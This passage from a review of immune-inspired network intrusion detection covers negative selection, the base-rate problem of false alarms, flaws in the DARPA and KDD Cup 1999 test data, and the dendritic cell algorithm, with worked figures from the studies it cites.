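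The first of these, 10011, shares its first four bits with the self string 10010 and its last three with the self string 01011. Every three-bit stretch of it therefore appears at the same position in one of those strings, so any chunk that matched it would also match self. In general, a hole for chunk detectors is a string that combines pieces of self strings in a new way.

Stibor considers "holes" a misleading name, because a detector needs them. Training never covers all normal behaviour, and a normal string that training missed will cause a false alarm unless it falls in a hole. The string 10011 falls in a hole, so it raises no alarm whether it is a harmless connection or an attack. The training data cannot distinguish the two cases.

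The number of holes depends on *r* and on the size of self. For 15-bit strings and *r* = 11, there are 10,240 possible chunks. By Stibor's formulas, about 3,800 survive against 2,048 random self strings, and about a quarter of nonself strings are holes. With 10,000 self strings, only about 80 chunks survive, and 95 percent of nonself strings are holes. Raising *r* towards the full string length removes the holes, but each detector then matches fewer strings, and the system starts to flag every normal string it has not seen before.

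The location of the holes also matters. In one experiment, Stibor scattered 1,000 points over a small region of a square and wrote each point as 16 bits, eight for each coordinate. Ideally, the holes would fill the gaps between these points, and the detectors would cover the rest of the square. This worked for *r* between 8 and 11, and best for 10. With smaller values, holes appeared well away from the region, because a chunk of fewer than eight bits can't contain a whole coordinate. With larger values, the detectors covered the region too, so new normal points would have raised alarms.

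If the parts of a string differ in length, there may be no value of *r* that suits them all. In LISYS, for example, a run of 12 bits is longer than the 8-bit code for an internal computer but covers less than half of a 32-bit outside address.

Stibor also tried 50 random scramblings of the bits, like those LISYS used to give different computers different holes. He tested them on the points from one such region and on a standard banana-shaped data set. The scramblings scattered the holes over the whole square and sometimes increased their number, which would make new normal points more likely to raise alarms. But Hofmeyr had found that scrambling helped to detect attacks that resembled self. Aickelin and colleagues describe a later LISYS study in which combining chunks with scrambling caught more attacks with fewer false alarms, although some of the gain came from the layout of the test network.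 Scrambling evidently suits some data better than others, and Stibor's artificial points may not be typical of network traffic.

### Features that matter in combination

Kim and Bentley also objected to contiguous matching because descriptions of known intrusions usually combine several features or events, which need not be adjacent in the string. Suppose an attack can be recognised only by an unusual number of packets, in position 5, together with an opening error, in position 25. No run of nine features includes both positions, so a detector cannot require both. Whether a detector can require two features together depends on the order in which the programmer happened to list them.

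A different matching rule could solve this, but the formulas for choosing the number of detectors assume contiguous matching, as do D'haeseleer and colleagues' faster algorithms for generating them. Anyone who changed the rule would have to guess how many detectors to make and go back to generating them by trial and error.

### Detectors as spheres

Some researchers represented each connection as a point in space instead of a string, with one dimension for each feature. A detector was then a sphere that contained no normal points. Aickelin and colleagues report that González and Dasgupta, who developed this approach, concluded that scaling was no longer a problem. Aickelin and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the same two researchers used three measures of traffic volume to look for five attacks. Negative selection had a detection rate of at most 85 percent, compared with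 95 percent for a method that stored all the normal samples and used about 100 times as much memory.

*A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) tested a later version by Ji and Dasgupta on data with many more features. This algorithm scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so all possible records fit into a cube with sides of length 1. It picks a random point and expands a sphere around it until the sphere reaches the nearest normal record. It repeats this from random points outside the existing spheres. It stops when about 100 random points in a row land inside existing spheres, which it treats as a sign that the spheres cover 99 percent of the space.

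The test data came from KDD Cup 1999, a public set of connection records with 41 features each. Stibor and colleagues drew 20 samples, each with 9,727 normal records and 39,256 attacks. They compared the spheres with two established statistical methods. A Parzen window estimates how densely normal records are packed around a point and flags records in sparse areas. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal records and leaves a chosen fraction outside, here 1 percent. They also tried putting a small sphere around every normal record and flagging whatever fell outside all of them.

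| Method | Attacks flagged | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Negative selection with spheres, best setting | 2.66% | 0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 99.82% | 0.99% |
| Parzen window | 99.93% | 0% |
| Small sphere around every normal record | 100% | 0% |

Stibor and colleagues tested each method on the same normal records they had used to train it, so the right-hand column means little. The method in the last row cannot flag a record that has its own sphere, so its perfect score was guaranteed. KDD Cup 1999 also has faults, which the next section covers. But neither problem explains why negative selection missed 97 percent of attacks that the other methods caught easily.

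The number of features seems to have made the difference. In his thesis, Stibor also tested the spheres on a data set with four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers. When trained on half the flowers of one species, the spheres detected 88 to almost 100 percent of the flowers from other species and flagged 1 to 13 percent of those from the species they were trained on. Stibor judged these results better than those of either statistical method.

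On the 41 features, the algorithm stopped after making 1.4 spheres on average. Stibor attributes this to the algorithm overestimating its coverage, because most of the volume of a 41-dimensional cube lies in its corners, which a sphere covers badly. The distances suggest another reason. Two random points in the cube are typically about 2.6 apart, whereas a random point is typically about 3.7 from any corner. In the two sample records that Stibor and colleagues print, one normal and one from an attack, most features are zero, so both records are fairly close to a corner. The first sphere can therefore probably grow to a radius of 3 or more before it reaches a normal record, and a sphere that large contains nearly all other random points. If so, the algorithm's estimate that it had covered almost the whole volume was correct, and the attacks were in the small part it had left out, next to the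 normal traffic.

Smaller spheres could fit into that part, but they cannot fill much space. The largest circle that fits inside a square covers 79 percent of it. In four dimensions, the largest sphere fills 31 percent of the cube, and in 41 dimensions it fills about 6 × 10<sup>−22</sup> of it. Covering nonself with random spheres is therefore hopeless when there are many features, unless the algorithm uses some information about where attacks are likely to be.

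In 2005, Stibor and colleagues were careful not to conclude that negative selection fails on all data with many dimensions. A year later, in his thesis, Stibor called the method unsuitable for real anomaly detection problems in general and recommended statistical methods, especially the one-class support vector machine. His experiments support this conclusion for random spheres. For strings, his argument depended largely on the amount of computation needed to make detectors, which soon fell.

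### Negative selection as a filter

Kim and Bentley had drawn a milder conclusion from their own experiment. They thought researchers were asking too much of negative selection, which in the body only removes harmful immune cells. Useful ones come from clonal selection, in which cells that bind to a germ multiply and, if they produce antibodies, also mutate. Kim and Bentley's *Towards an Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection* presents an algorithm that works in a similar way.

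The algorithm starts with 300 random rules of the form "if the protocol is TCP or UDP, and the number of packets is below 10, flag it". In each round, it repeatedly draws a small group of rules and a known nonself example, and rewards the rule that matches the example. It then creates new rules by combining parts of two of the most successful rules and making occasional random changes. In the negative selection step, it discards any new rule that matches a self example. A rule can combine any features and ignore the others, so the order of the features no longer matters.

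Kim and Bentley tested the algorithm on three standard data sets, none of which contained network traffic. With ten rules in each group, it detected 96 percent of malignant tumours in breast cancer data and flagged 5 percent of benign ones. In voting records of US politicians, it detected 92 percent of one party's members and flagged 4 percent of the other's. On the iris flower data, its detection rate was at least 95 percent and its false-alarm rate at most 5 percent. The filter removed every rule that matched a self example from training, but the surviving rules still flagged up to 10 percent of new self examples in some settings.

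These results were much better than those on mail traffic, but the task was also different. The algorithm learns from labelled examples of nonself, which for intrusion detection means known attacks. Kim and Bentley describe it as a way of building a misuse detector, also called a signature detector. Its rules may also match variants of known attacks, but negative selection was originally used because it could learn from normal traffic alone, and this algorithm does not.

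### Strings without a list of detectors

Every algorithm for finding string detectors that Stibor reviewed in 2006 needed time or memory that grew exponentially with *r*, and this growth still looked unavoidable. He showed that the search for contiguous detectors can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem, which asks for true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions. No fast general method for such problems was known. Stibor suspected that finding all the detectors would always take at least 2<sup>*r*</sup> steps, but acknowledged that he had not proved it. His translation shows that finding detectors is no harder than satisfiability, but it could still be much easier.

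It was easier, provided that a program does not write the detectors out one by one. In 2009 Elberfeld and Textor, in *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, showed how to construct a compressed representation of all valid detectors in polynomial time, for any self set and any *r*. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

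Chunk detectors show why this is possible. A chunk detector is valid if no self string has its pattern at its position. A program can therefore store the patterns that self strings have at each position, and flag any new string with a pattern that isn't stored for that position. This gives the same alarms as a complete set of chunk detectors, without generating the detectors. Contiguous detectors require a more complicated data structure, because each must avoid matching self strings at every position at once.

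*Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (Elberfeld and Textor, 2011) presented an algorithm that also made checking a new string fast, in time proportional to the string's length. Its training time is at worst proportional to the product of the number of self strings, their length, *r*, and the alphabet size. For Kim and Bentley's 154 strings, this product is about 457,000. For Stibor's hypothetical network with 32 million self strings, it is about 38 billion, which an ordinary computer can manage.

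These algorithms came too late to influence most opinions of the method. In *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, Textor (2012) notes that performance problems had already led many researchers to conclude that negative selection was not competitive. His study, on 14 data sets, was the first to evaluate chunk and contiguous detectors with the efficient algorithms. Earlier tests had generally used only the incomplete set of detectors that researchers could feasibly generate.

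Textor points out in *Negative Selection Algorithms* that a complete set of detectors catches as much as any set can for a given *r*. For the same reason, it also raises the most false alarms. The holes remain, and someone still has to choose *r* and the order of the features. Most importantly, an alarm still means only that a string contains a pattern that was absent from the training data. Glickman and colleagues had already tried full coverage on a real network, where their table of known connections caught nearly all attack packets but raised about 100 false alarms a day. The 2011 algorithm could have given Kim and Bentley complete coverage within seconds, but it would probably have flagged more of the normal mail as well as more of the attack recordings.

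## Rare attacks, false alarms and weak test data (1999–2010)

Before researchers made negative selection fast, others had given reasons to expect too many false alarms from any anomaly detector. Their reasons concerned the traffic and the test data, which better detectors could not change.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (1999) begins *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical example. A disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Overlooking the rarity of the disease is called the base-rate fallacy.

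The same reasoning gives the precision of an intrusion detector. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* events, *Nb* are attacks, and the detector flags *Nbd* of them. It also flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* harmless events. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

precision = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*],

which is Bayes' rule applied to alarms.

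Axelsson applied the formula to an imaginary site with a few tens of Unix workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties too. The site logs a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions. From an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs, he estimated that each affects ten records. Twenty records in a million make a base rate of 2 in 100,000, which gives these results:

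| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Even a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 100,000 is wrong in a third of its alarms. The 1999 paper misprints the share of alarms that are real as 0.66 percent, but its arithmetic is right. Missing three attacks in ten makes little difference to that share, whereas raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold makes nearly all the alarms false. When attacks are rare, there are about *f*/(*bd*) false alarms for every real one, where *f* is the false-positive rate, *b* is the base rate of attacks and *d* is the detection rate. For at least half the alarms to be real, *f* must be no higher than about *bd*.

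Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998 percent of this site's events correctly.

Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. In the expanded version of his argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he drew instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

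### What counts as one event

The requirement of 1 in 100,000 depends on what the detector classifies. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so his site has 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions. Suppose that the same records form 5,000 sessions, a number invented for illustration, or that the detector gives one verdict a day on each of 24 users. If the two intrusions involve different sessions and different users, the false-positive rates that correspond to one false alarm a day are as follows:

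| Unit | Units per day | Intrusions per day | Rate that gives one false alarm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten records | 100,000 | 2 | 0.001% |
| Session | 5,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| User | 24 | 2 | 4.5% |

With perfect detection, two in three alarms are real in every row, but the tolerable false-positive rate varies by a factor of about 4,500, so the figure of 1 in 100,000 is not a general law. Whatever the unit, a site with two intrusions a day can tolerate about one false alarm a day.

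Larger units make this easier to achieve only if the extra data help the detector tell attacks from harmless activity. They also make an alarm less useful, since an alarm about one user's day at Axelsson's site would leave the security officer with about 42,000 records to search. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and that an intruder using someone else's account might leave traces in many more.

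DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set a target of 0.1 percent for false alarms without specifying 0.1 percent of what. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that the right unit for measuring the rate is the data the system examines before deciding whether to raise an alarm. That unit is a packet for a program that checks packets one by one, and a session for one that follows a whole exchange between two computers. If a detector makes a million decisions a day, DARPA's target allows about 1,000 false alarms a day.

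Some critics of Axelsson argued that a detector can tolerate a higher error rate if it first discards all packets whose protocol rules out an attack, because it then has far fewer left to judge. McHugh partly accepted this, since a program can do such screening with almost no errors. LISYS screened its traffic this way and averaged only 1.76 false alarms a day. At that rate, though, a network with one intrusion a week would still have about 12 false alarms for every intrusion.

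Axelsson also compared his requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. He found only one suitable study of anomaly detectors, from 1993, and all the false-positive rates it reported were at least ten times too high.

Two methods that monitored system calls came close to Axelsson's requirement in tests on nine Unix programs, with data mostly from working machines. Axelsson did not count these methods as anomaly detection, although by his own description they learned normal patterns of system calls, much as Forrest and colleagues' prototype had. His evidence against anomaly detectors in particular was therefore thin. He conceded that proving intrusion detection could not meet his standard would take as much work as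 proving it could.

A signature detector in a DARPA-sponsored evaluation also came close. US export restrictions prevented Axelsson from examining the data, and he suspected that the harmless traffic in the test was too similar to the traffic the developers had used to tune their systems.

### A network that was too tidy

Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the DARPA evaluations in 1998 and 1999. To protect privacy, its staff generated artificial traffic resembling an Air Force base's and inserted attacks into it. According to the laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three training weeks in 1999 contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn from them. Few other public recordings included both labelled attacks and full packet contents, and researchers used the DARPA recordings for years.

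McHugh complained that Lincoln Laboratory had published no evidence that a detector would raise as many false alarms on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. Real networks are full of malformed packets and floods caused by faulty software, and he found no sign that the simulation included them. The 1998 attacks also included fewer probes, in which someone looks for weaknesses, than attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine (64 versus 114), although probes were by far the most common attack in practice.

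The amount of traffic also seemed too small. McHugh estimated that it averaged a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. Lincoln Laboratory reported the number of false alarms per day, so light traffic made every detector look better. McHugh thought the same systems might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day on a busier network.

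*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) found specific faults, including one in "time to live", a counter in each packet that routers reduce so that lost packets eventually expire. In many attacks, this counter was one lower than in the harmless traffic. Mahoney and Chan believed that the staff had generated the attacks and the harmless traffic on different physical machines. A detector could therefore recognise an attack by the laboratory machine that sent it, which would not help on a real network.

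To show how much such accidents mattered, they built a detector that "could not possibly work". It read one byte of the packet that opens a connection and raised an alarm if that value had not appeared in the training data. When it read the time-to-live counter, it caught 24 of 177 attacks with only 4 false alarms. When it read the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 attacks, or 45 percent, with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official evaluation had caught between 40 and 55 percent of the attacks they were designed to detect with up to 100 false alarms.

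Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server. The address detector raised no alarms, because every value of that byte now appeared in training. The time-to-live detector caught 5 attacks, with 43 false alarms. In the simulated training traffic, only 29 outside addresses opened connections, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1 percent of the traffic. The real server received connections from 24,924 addresses, more than half of which appeared only in the second half of the recording. A new address was a good sign of an attack in the simulation, but on a public web server it usually belongs to a new visitor.

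They also retested more serious detectors, including four of their own. For each attack that a detector caught, they judged whether the feature that had triggered the alarm had anything to do with the attack. The table gives the results at 100 false alarms, which is ten a day:

| Detector | Caught in simulated traffic | Of these, for a plausible reason | Caught in mixed traffic | Of these, for a plausible reason |
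|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

NETAD had apparently caught nearly three quarters of the attacks, but fewer than half of these detections were plausible. When real traffic was mixed with the simulated traffic, NETAD caught less than a quarter of the attacks. Mahoney and Chan admitted that the judgements of plausibility were partly subjective. The real traffic came from one server and contained some attacks of its own, which may have hidden some of the simulated ones. Even so, every detector lost more than half of its detections, and most of the lost detections should not have been possible.

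### KDD Cup 1999

Many researchers worked not with the DARPA recordings themselves but with KDD Cup 1999, the collection of connection records on which Stibor and colleagues had tested negative selection with spheres. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) recounts that the organisers of a data-mining contest derived it from the 1998 DARPA data. According to OpenML, a public repository of data sets, they turned seven weeks of traffic into about five million training records. The collection therefore had the faults of the DARPA simulation as well as others of its own.

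*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee et al., 2009) described two faults that made the data set a very poor test of anomaly detectors. About 78 percent of the training records and 75 percent of the test records were duplicates, so a detector that recognised one common attack got credit for it thousands of times. Most of the records were also very easy to classify. Tavallaee and colleagues proposed a replacement, NSL-KDD, made of selected records from the original. According to the University of New Brunswick, which distributes NSL-KDD, they graded each record by how many of 21 trained classifiers labelled it correctly.

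Attacks were also far too common, making up 80 percent of the records in the samples that Stibor and colleagues drew from KDD Cup 1999. Such a high base rate inflates precision, the share of alarms that are real. If a detector caught 70 percent of attacks and flagged 5 percent of harmless records, 98 percent of its alarms would be real on those samples, compared with about one in 3,600 at Axelsson's site.

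The collection was unreliable even for ranking methods. When it had been in use for nearly a decade, Engen, Vincent and Phalp noted in *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* that published findings based on it conflicted.

### Are attacks rare, and are they unusual?

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so a program could detect intrusions by looking for abnormal use. Gates and Taylor (2006) objected in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* that researchers had extended this idea from single computers to whole networks without checking whether it still held. They listed nine assumptions they doubted. Their article reports no new experiments, but it collects evidence from studies of real traffic.

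Some evidence contradicts the assumption that attacks are rare. On one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded.

This does not refute Axelsson's argument, because the base rate that has to be low is that of events an administrator would act on, and most scans are not among them. McHugh had observed that many users set their systems to ignore short scans, which were very common and seldom led to anything worse. If a detector counts every scan as an attack, nearly all its alarms may be correct, but few will be worth investigating. If scans are excluded, the detector still has to find real intrusions, which are as rare as before.

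Common attacks cause a different problem, because they get into the training data. Gates and Taylor argued that attack-free recordings of real networks do not exist unless someone cleans them. The developers of one detector, NATE, had to do a great deal of screening to remove scans from their traffic. Other researchers kept only the patterns that recurred on three different days, on the assumption that attacks would not persist that long. Where scanning goes on every day, that assumption fails. Simulated traffic avoids the problem but has the faults that Mahoney and Chan found. (Gates and Taylor misreport that study as finding higher detection rates on mixed traffic, when the rates were lower.)

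They also questioned whether unusual activity is usually hostile. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network traced its anomalies to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. In 2005, another group sorted the anomalies it could detect into eight classes, only four of them potentially malicious. The others included equipment failures and sudden crowds of legitimate visitors. Conversely, attackers can disguise attacks as normal activity.

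Gates and Taylor found researchers surprisingly tolerant of false alarms. One group had reported a false-positive rate of 14 percent for its best setting, and another described 4.6 percent as "only". Kim and Bentley's detectors, which flagged 12.6 percent of unseen normal connections, were therefore not unusual. Even a 1 percent rate can mean thousands of false alarms a day on a busy network. The same alarm may also be correct at one site and false at another, since file-sharing traffic may break the rules of a military network but be acceptable at a university.

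### Learning what attacks are not

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning had succeeded in so many fields but was rarely used to detect intrusions on working networks. They argued that learning algorithms are good at finding things similar to those they have seen before. A spam filter, for example, learns from large numbers of both unwanted and legitimate messages. An anomaly detector has no examples of attacks, so it needs training data that cover all normal behaviour. They called this condition a closed world, and network traffic does not meet it.

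Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation or text recognition. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, and a spelling checker can fix many of the mistakes made by software that reads printed text. But a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. An error rate that is excellent for recommending books may therefore be too high for detecting intrusions.

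Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap". An anomaly detector can report that a computer sent far more data than usual last night, but the administrator wants to know whether someone stole files or a backup ran late. The detector has learned only what is normal, so its alarm contains no explanation, whereas a signature detector at least identifies the attack it matched. Without an explanation, each alarm takes longer to investigate, which matters a great deal when 12 alarms in 13 are false.

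Traffic is also more variable than outsiders expect. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change sharply within minutes on the same network. Totals over hours or days are steadier, but a brief attack may not show up in them. Sommer and Paxson considered the DARPA and KDD data too old and too flawed for new studies, but organisations seldom released recordings of real traffic because of what they might reveal. Sommer and Paxson also urged researchers to look closely at what had triggered each alarm, including the correct ones. For example, the one-byte detector's scores looked good until Mahoney and Chan examined what it was responding to.

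None of this proves that anomaly detection cannot work, and Sommer and Paxson said explicitly that they did not want to discourage it. Their arguments apply most strongly to a detector meant to find any attack on any network, and less to one with a narrower task.

### How defenders of anomaly detection replied

One reply was to narrow the task. Gates and Taylor recommended first choosing particular malicious activities, then working out which of their characteristics would look unusual. Sommer and Paxson gave similar advice. The system-call methods that came close to Axelsson's requirement support this advice, because each program's behaviour is far more regular than a network's traffic. But a narrow detector is less able to catch attacks that nobody had thought of, which was the original hope.

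Information about what each machine is for can also reduce false alarms. LISYS ignored public web servers because new visitors are normal there, but a new address is more suspicious when it connects to a service that requires a password. Mahoney and Chan used this distinction when they judged which detections were plausible. A detector can use it too, if someone records each machine's purpose and keeps the record up to date.

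Combining two detectors can greatly improve precision, but the gain depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose that two detectors at Axelsson's site each catch 70 percent of attacks and flag one harmless event in 1,000. Alone, each has a precision of about 1.4 percent. If their errors are independent and the system raises an alarm only when both agree, precision rises to 91 percent, although detection falls to 49 percent. If the second detector instead flags a tenth of the harmless events that the first flags, precision is only 9 percent. Such overlap is difficult to avoid if both detectors respond to unfamiliarity, because a misconfigured server, for example, may trigger both.

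The last reply was to stop treating every anomaly as an alarm. MINDS, a detector developed at the University of Minnesota, scores how anomalous each connection is and groups similar anomalies, so an analyst can start with the most unusual and does not have to examine each one separately. This limits the workload but does not change the base rate. If an analyst at Axelsson's site reviews the 20 highest-scoring events each day, at most two can be intrusions. That may be acceptable if each review takes a minute. Gates and Taylor objected that the most unusual events are not necessarily the most important, and wanted detectors to identify the type of anomaly as well. Ranking also works only if someone can review the cases before the system acts on them, which is seldom possible for a filter that must respond to each chat message immediately.

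## Danger theory and the dendritic cell algorithm (2002–2013)

Most of the detectors described so far treated unfamiliar activity as a possible attack. In 2002 the computer scientists Uwe Aickelin and Steve Cayzer suggested basing detectors on danger theory, a newer theory of immunity in which the immune system responds to foreign material only when there are signs of damage. Such a detector might ignore unfamiliar but harmless activity, which caused many of the false alarms.

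### Danger theory

The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed danger theory in 1994 to explain why the immune system doesn't attack everything foreign. It ignores food and the millions of bacteria in the gut, and a pregnant woman's body tolerates a foetus with foreign proteins. Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer explain in *Detecting Danger* that Matzinger's answer depends on how cells die. A cell at the end of its normal life shuts down in an orderly way and releases molecules that calm the immune system. A cell that dies unexpectedly, for example from an infection, breaks apart and spills its contents, which act as danger signals.

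Dendritic cells in tissue respond to both kinds of molecule while collecting protein fragments from their surroundings. If a dendritic cell has mostly met danger signals, it matures fully and activates T cells that recognise the fragments it carries. If it has mostly met signs of orderly death, it becomes "semi-mature" and makes those T cells tolerant of the fragments. The immune system can therefore attack a protein or leave it alone, depending on the state of the tissue where the dendritic cell found it.

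### The 2003 proposal

*Danger Theory* (Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues, 2003) proposed an intrusion detection system along these lines. Two of its five authors, Kim and Bentley, had shown experimentally how badly negative selection could scale. The paper pointed out that self and nonself both grow with the network and keep changing. Only a small part of nonself is harmful, and some of self is harmful too, as when an employee misuses an account. If alarms depend on damage, a new but harmless connection need not trigger one, and nobody has to map everything normal. Immunologists were still arguing about Matzinger's theory, but Aickelin and colleagues thought their system could work even if the theory was wrong about the body.

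The researchers still had to define damage to a computer. They proposed sorting the alerts from existing detectors into two groups. "Necrotic" alerts would indicate actual harm, and "apoptotic" alerts (named after orderly cell death) would indicate actions that might be legitimate or preparation for an attack. For example, someone planning to flood a network with traffic may first scan it for vulnerable machines. The system would learn to associate any kind of scanning with the later damage, so an attacker could not avoid detection by switching to a different scanning tool.

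The algorithm that grew out of this plan instead treated signals modelled on orderly cell death as evidence that nothing was wrong. The biology evidently did not determine what the signals on a computer should be.

Garrett (2005), in *How Do We Evaluate Artificial Immune Systems?*, considered this the main problem. He called a method useful if it was distinct from existing methods and produced results that were better, faster or otherwise unobtainable. He judged negative selection distinct, but hardly anyone had compared it with other methods, so he could not say with much confidence that it was effective. He thought danger theory was too new to grade. He also objected that a system that relies on damage apparently has to suffer some before it can protect anything, whereas negative selection needs only examples of normal data. But he saw great potential in such a system if it could learn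 on its own which measurements mattered.

### How the dendritic cell algorithm works

The algorithm receives two streams of data. One consists of measurements of the whole machine, usually taken every second and scaled to run from 0 to 100. Before it runs, a person assigns each measurement to a category:

- An *attack sign* (*P*) reliably accompanies attacks. An example is the number of network errors per second.
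- A *danger signal* (*D*) tends to rise during attacks but can rise for innocent reasons, like the number of packets sent per second.
- A *safe signal* (*S*) indicates normal operation, such as a steady rate of sending.

The algorithm models attack signs on molecules that only microbes make. They come from a theory by the immunologist Charles Janeway rather than danger theory, but the algorithm gives them twice the weight of danger signals. An optional fourth category, inflammation, amplifies the other three.

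The other stream consists of the items to be judged. In the port-scan experiments, every system call by a program added that program's identification number to a common store. The algorithm uses these numbers only to track which program was active when, and never examines the calls themselves.

A population of simulated cells, typically 100, then processes both streams:

1. Every second, each cell collects some items from the store and reads the current signals.
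2. It calculates three weighted sums of the signals and adds them to its running totals.
3. When its lifespan total passes a limit called the migration threshold, the cell stops collecting. Thresholds are random, so some cells collect for longer than others.
4. If the cell's mature total is higher than its semi-mature total, it labels everything it has collected 1, for suspicious. Otherwise it labels everything 0. A new cell takes its place.
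5. Each program's final score is the share of its items labelled 1.

With the relative weights that Greensmith and colleagues recommend, and leaving out inflammation, the sums are:

lifespan = 2*P* + *D* + 3*S*

mature = 2*P* + *D* − 3*S*

semi-mature = *S*

Suppose a mail program is active for one quiet second, and a scanning program for the next two (the figures are invented):

| Second | *P* | *D* | *S* | Lifespan | Mature | Semi-mature |
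|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mail) | 0 | 10 | 50 | 160 | −140 | 50 |
| 2 (scan) | 50 | 60 | 10 | 190 | 130 | 10 |
| 3 (scan) | 50 | 60 | 10 | 190 | 130 | 10 |

Three cells, with thresholds of 150, 180 and 400, each collect one item a second. The first cell reaches its threshold every second, so it and its replacements label each second's item separately, giving the mail item a 0 and both scan items a 1.

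The second cell is still below 180 after one second and stops after two. Its mature total is −10 and its semi-mature total is 60, so it labels both its items 0, although one came from the scanner. Its replacement labels the last scan item 1. The third cell collects for all three seconds. Its mature total of 120 exceeds its semi-mature total of 70, so it labels all its items 1, including the mail.

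The mail program has one suspicious label out of three, a score of 0.33. The scanner has five out of six, or 0.83. Using many cells with different thresholds evens out individual mistakes like these, but it cannot correct mistakes caused by programs running at the same time. If a web browser had been running throughout seconds 2 and 3, the cells would have collected its items under the same conditions as the scanner's, and it would also have scored about 0.83.

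### The port-scan experiments

The first tests used medical data rather than computer security data. In *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection* (2006), Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin ran the algorithm on 700 breast cancer records, 240 in one class and 460 in the other. It made 57 errors when the records were sorted by class and 349 when they were in random order. Assigning every record to the larger class would have produced only 240 errors. Since a cell gives all its items the same label, the method only works if items that arrive close together belong to the same class.

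They then logged in to a Linux machine remotely and ran nmap, a free scanning program, to check about 1,000 network addresses. Half a minute later they copied a file to another machine, as an example of harmless activity. The attack sign was the number of "destination unreachable" errors, which occur when a scan tries an address that no machine is using. The danger signal was the number of packets sent per second, and the safe signal was the steadiness of that rate. They tried four set-ups, ten times each. The weight in the second column is the one applied to the safe signal in the mature sum:

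| Signals | Safe weight | Scan's score | File transfer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, safe | −1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Danger, safe, attack sign | −1 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Danger, safe, attack sign | −2 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| All of these and inflammation | −2 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The scan scored far higher than the file transfer every time. But changing one weight more than halved the transfer's score, and adding the inflammation signal, which represented the absence of a user, nearly doubled it again. A harmless program's score therefore depended heavily on settings the experimenters chose.

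Another series from 2006 tested the choice of signals directly. Greensmith, Aickelin and Twycross (2009), in *Articulation and Clarification of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, recorded ten sessions with a scan, ten with a file transfer and ten with only a remote login. They then deliberately put some signals in the wrong categories:

| Assignment of signals | Scan | Login service during the scan | File transfer |
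|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Attack sign and danger swapped | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Attack sign and safe swapped | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With the signals assigned as intended, any alarm threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 classified every process in the scan sessions correctly. In the sessions with only a login, every process scored zero. Swapping the attack sign with the danger signal did little harm, since both count towards an alarm. Swapping the attack sign with the safe signal gave every process in the file-transfer sessions the maximum score, because an idle machine now constantly produced "attack signs".

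The attack sign was also useless by itself. In three of the ten scan sessions, there was too little of it to produce any scores. In the other seven, every program scored 1 because no cell could become "semi-mature" without a safe signal.

### A browser next to the scan

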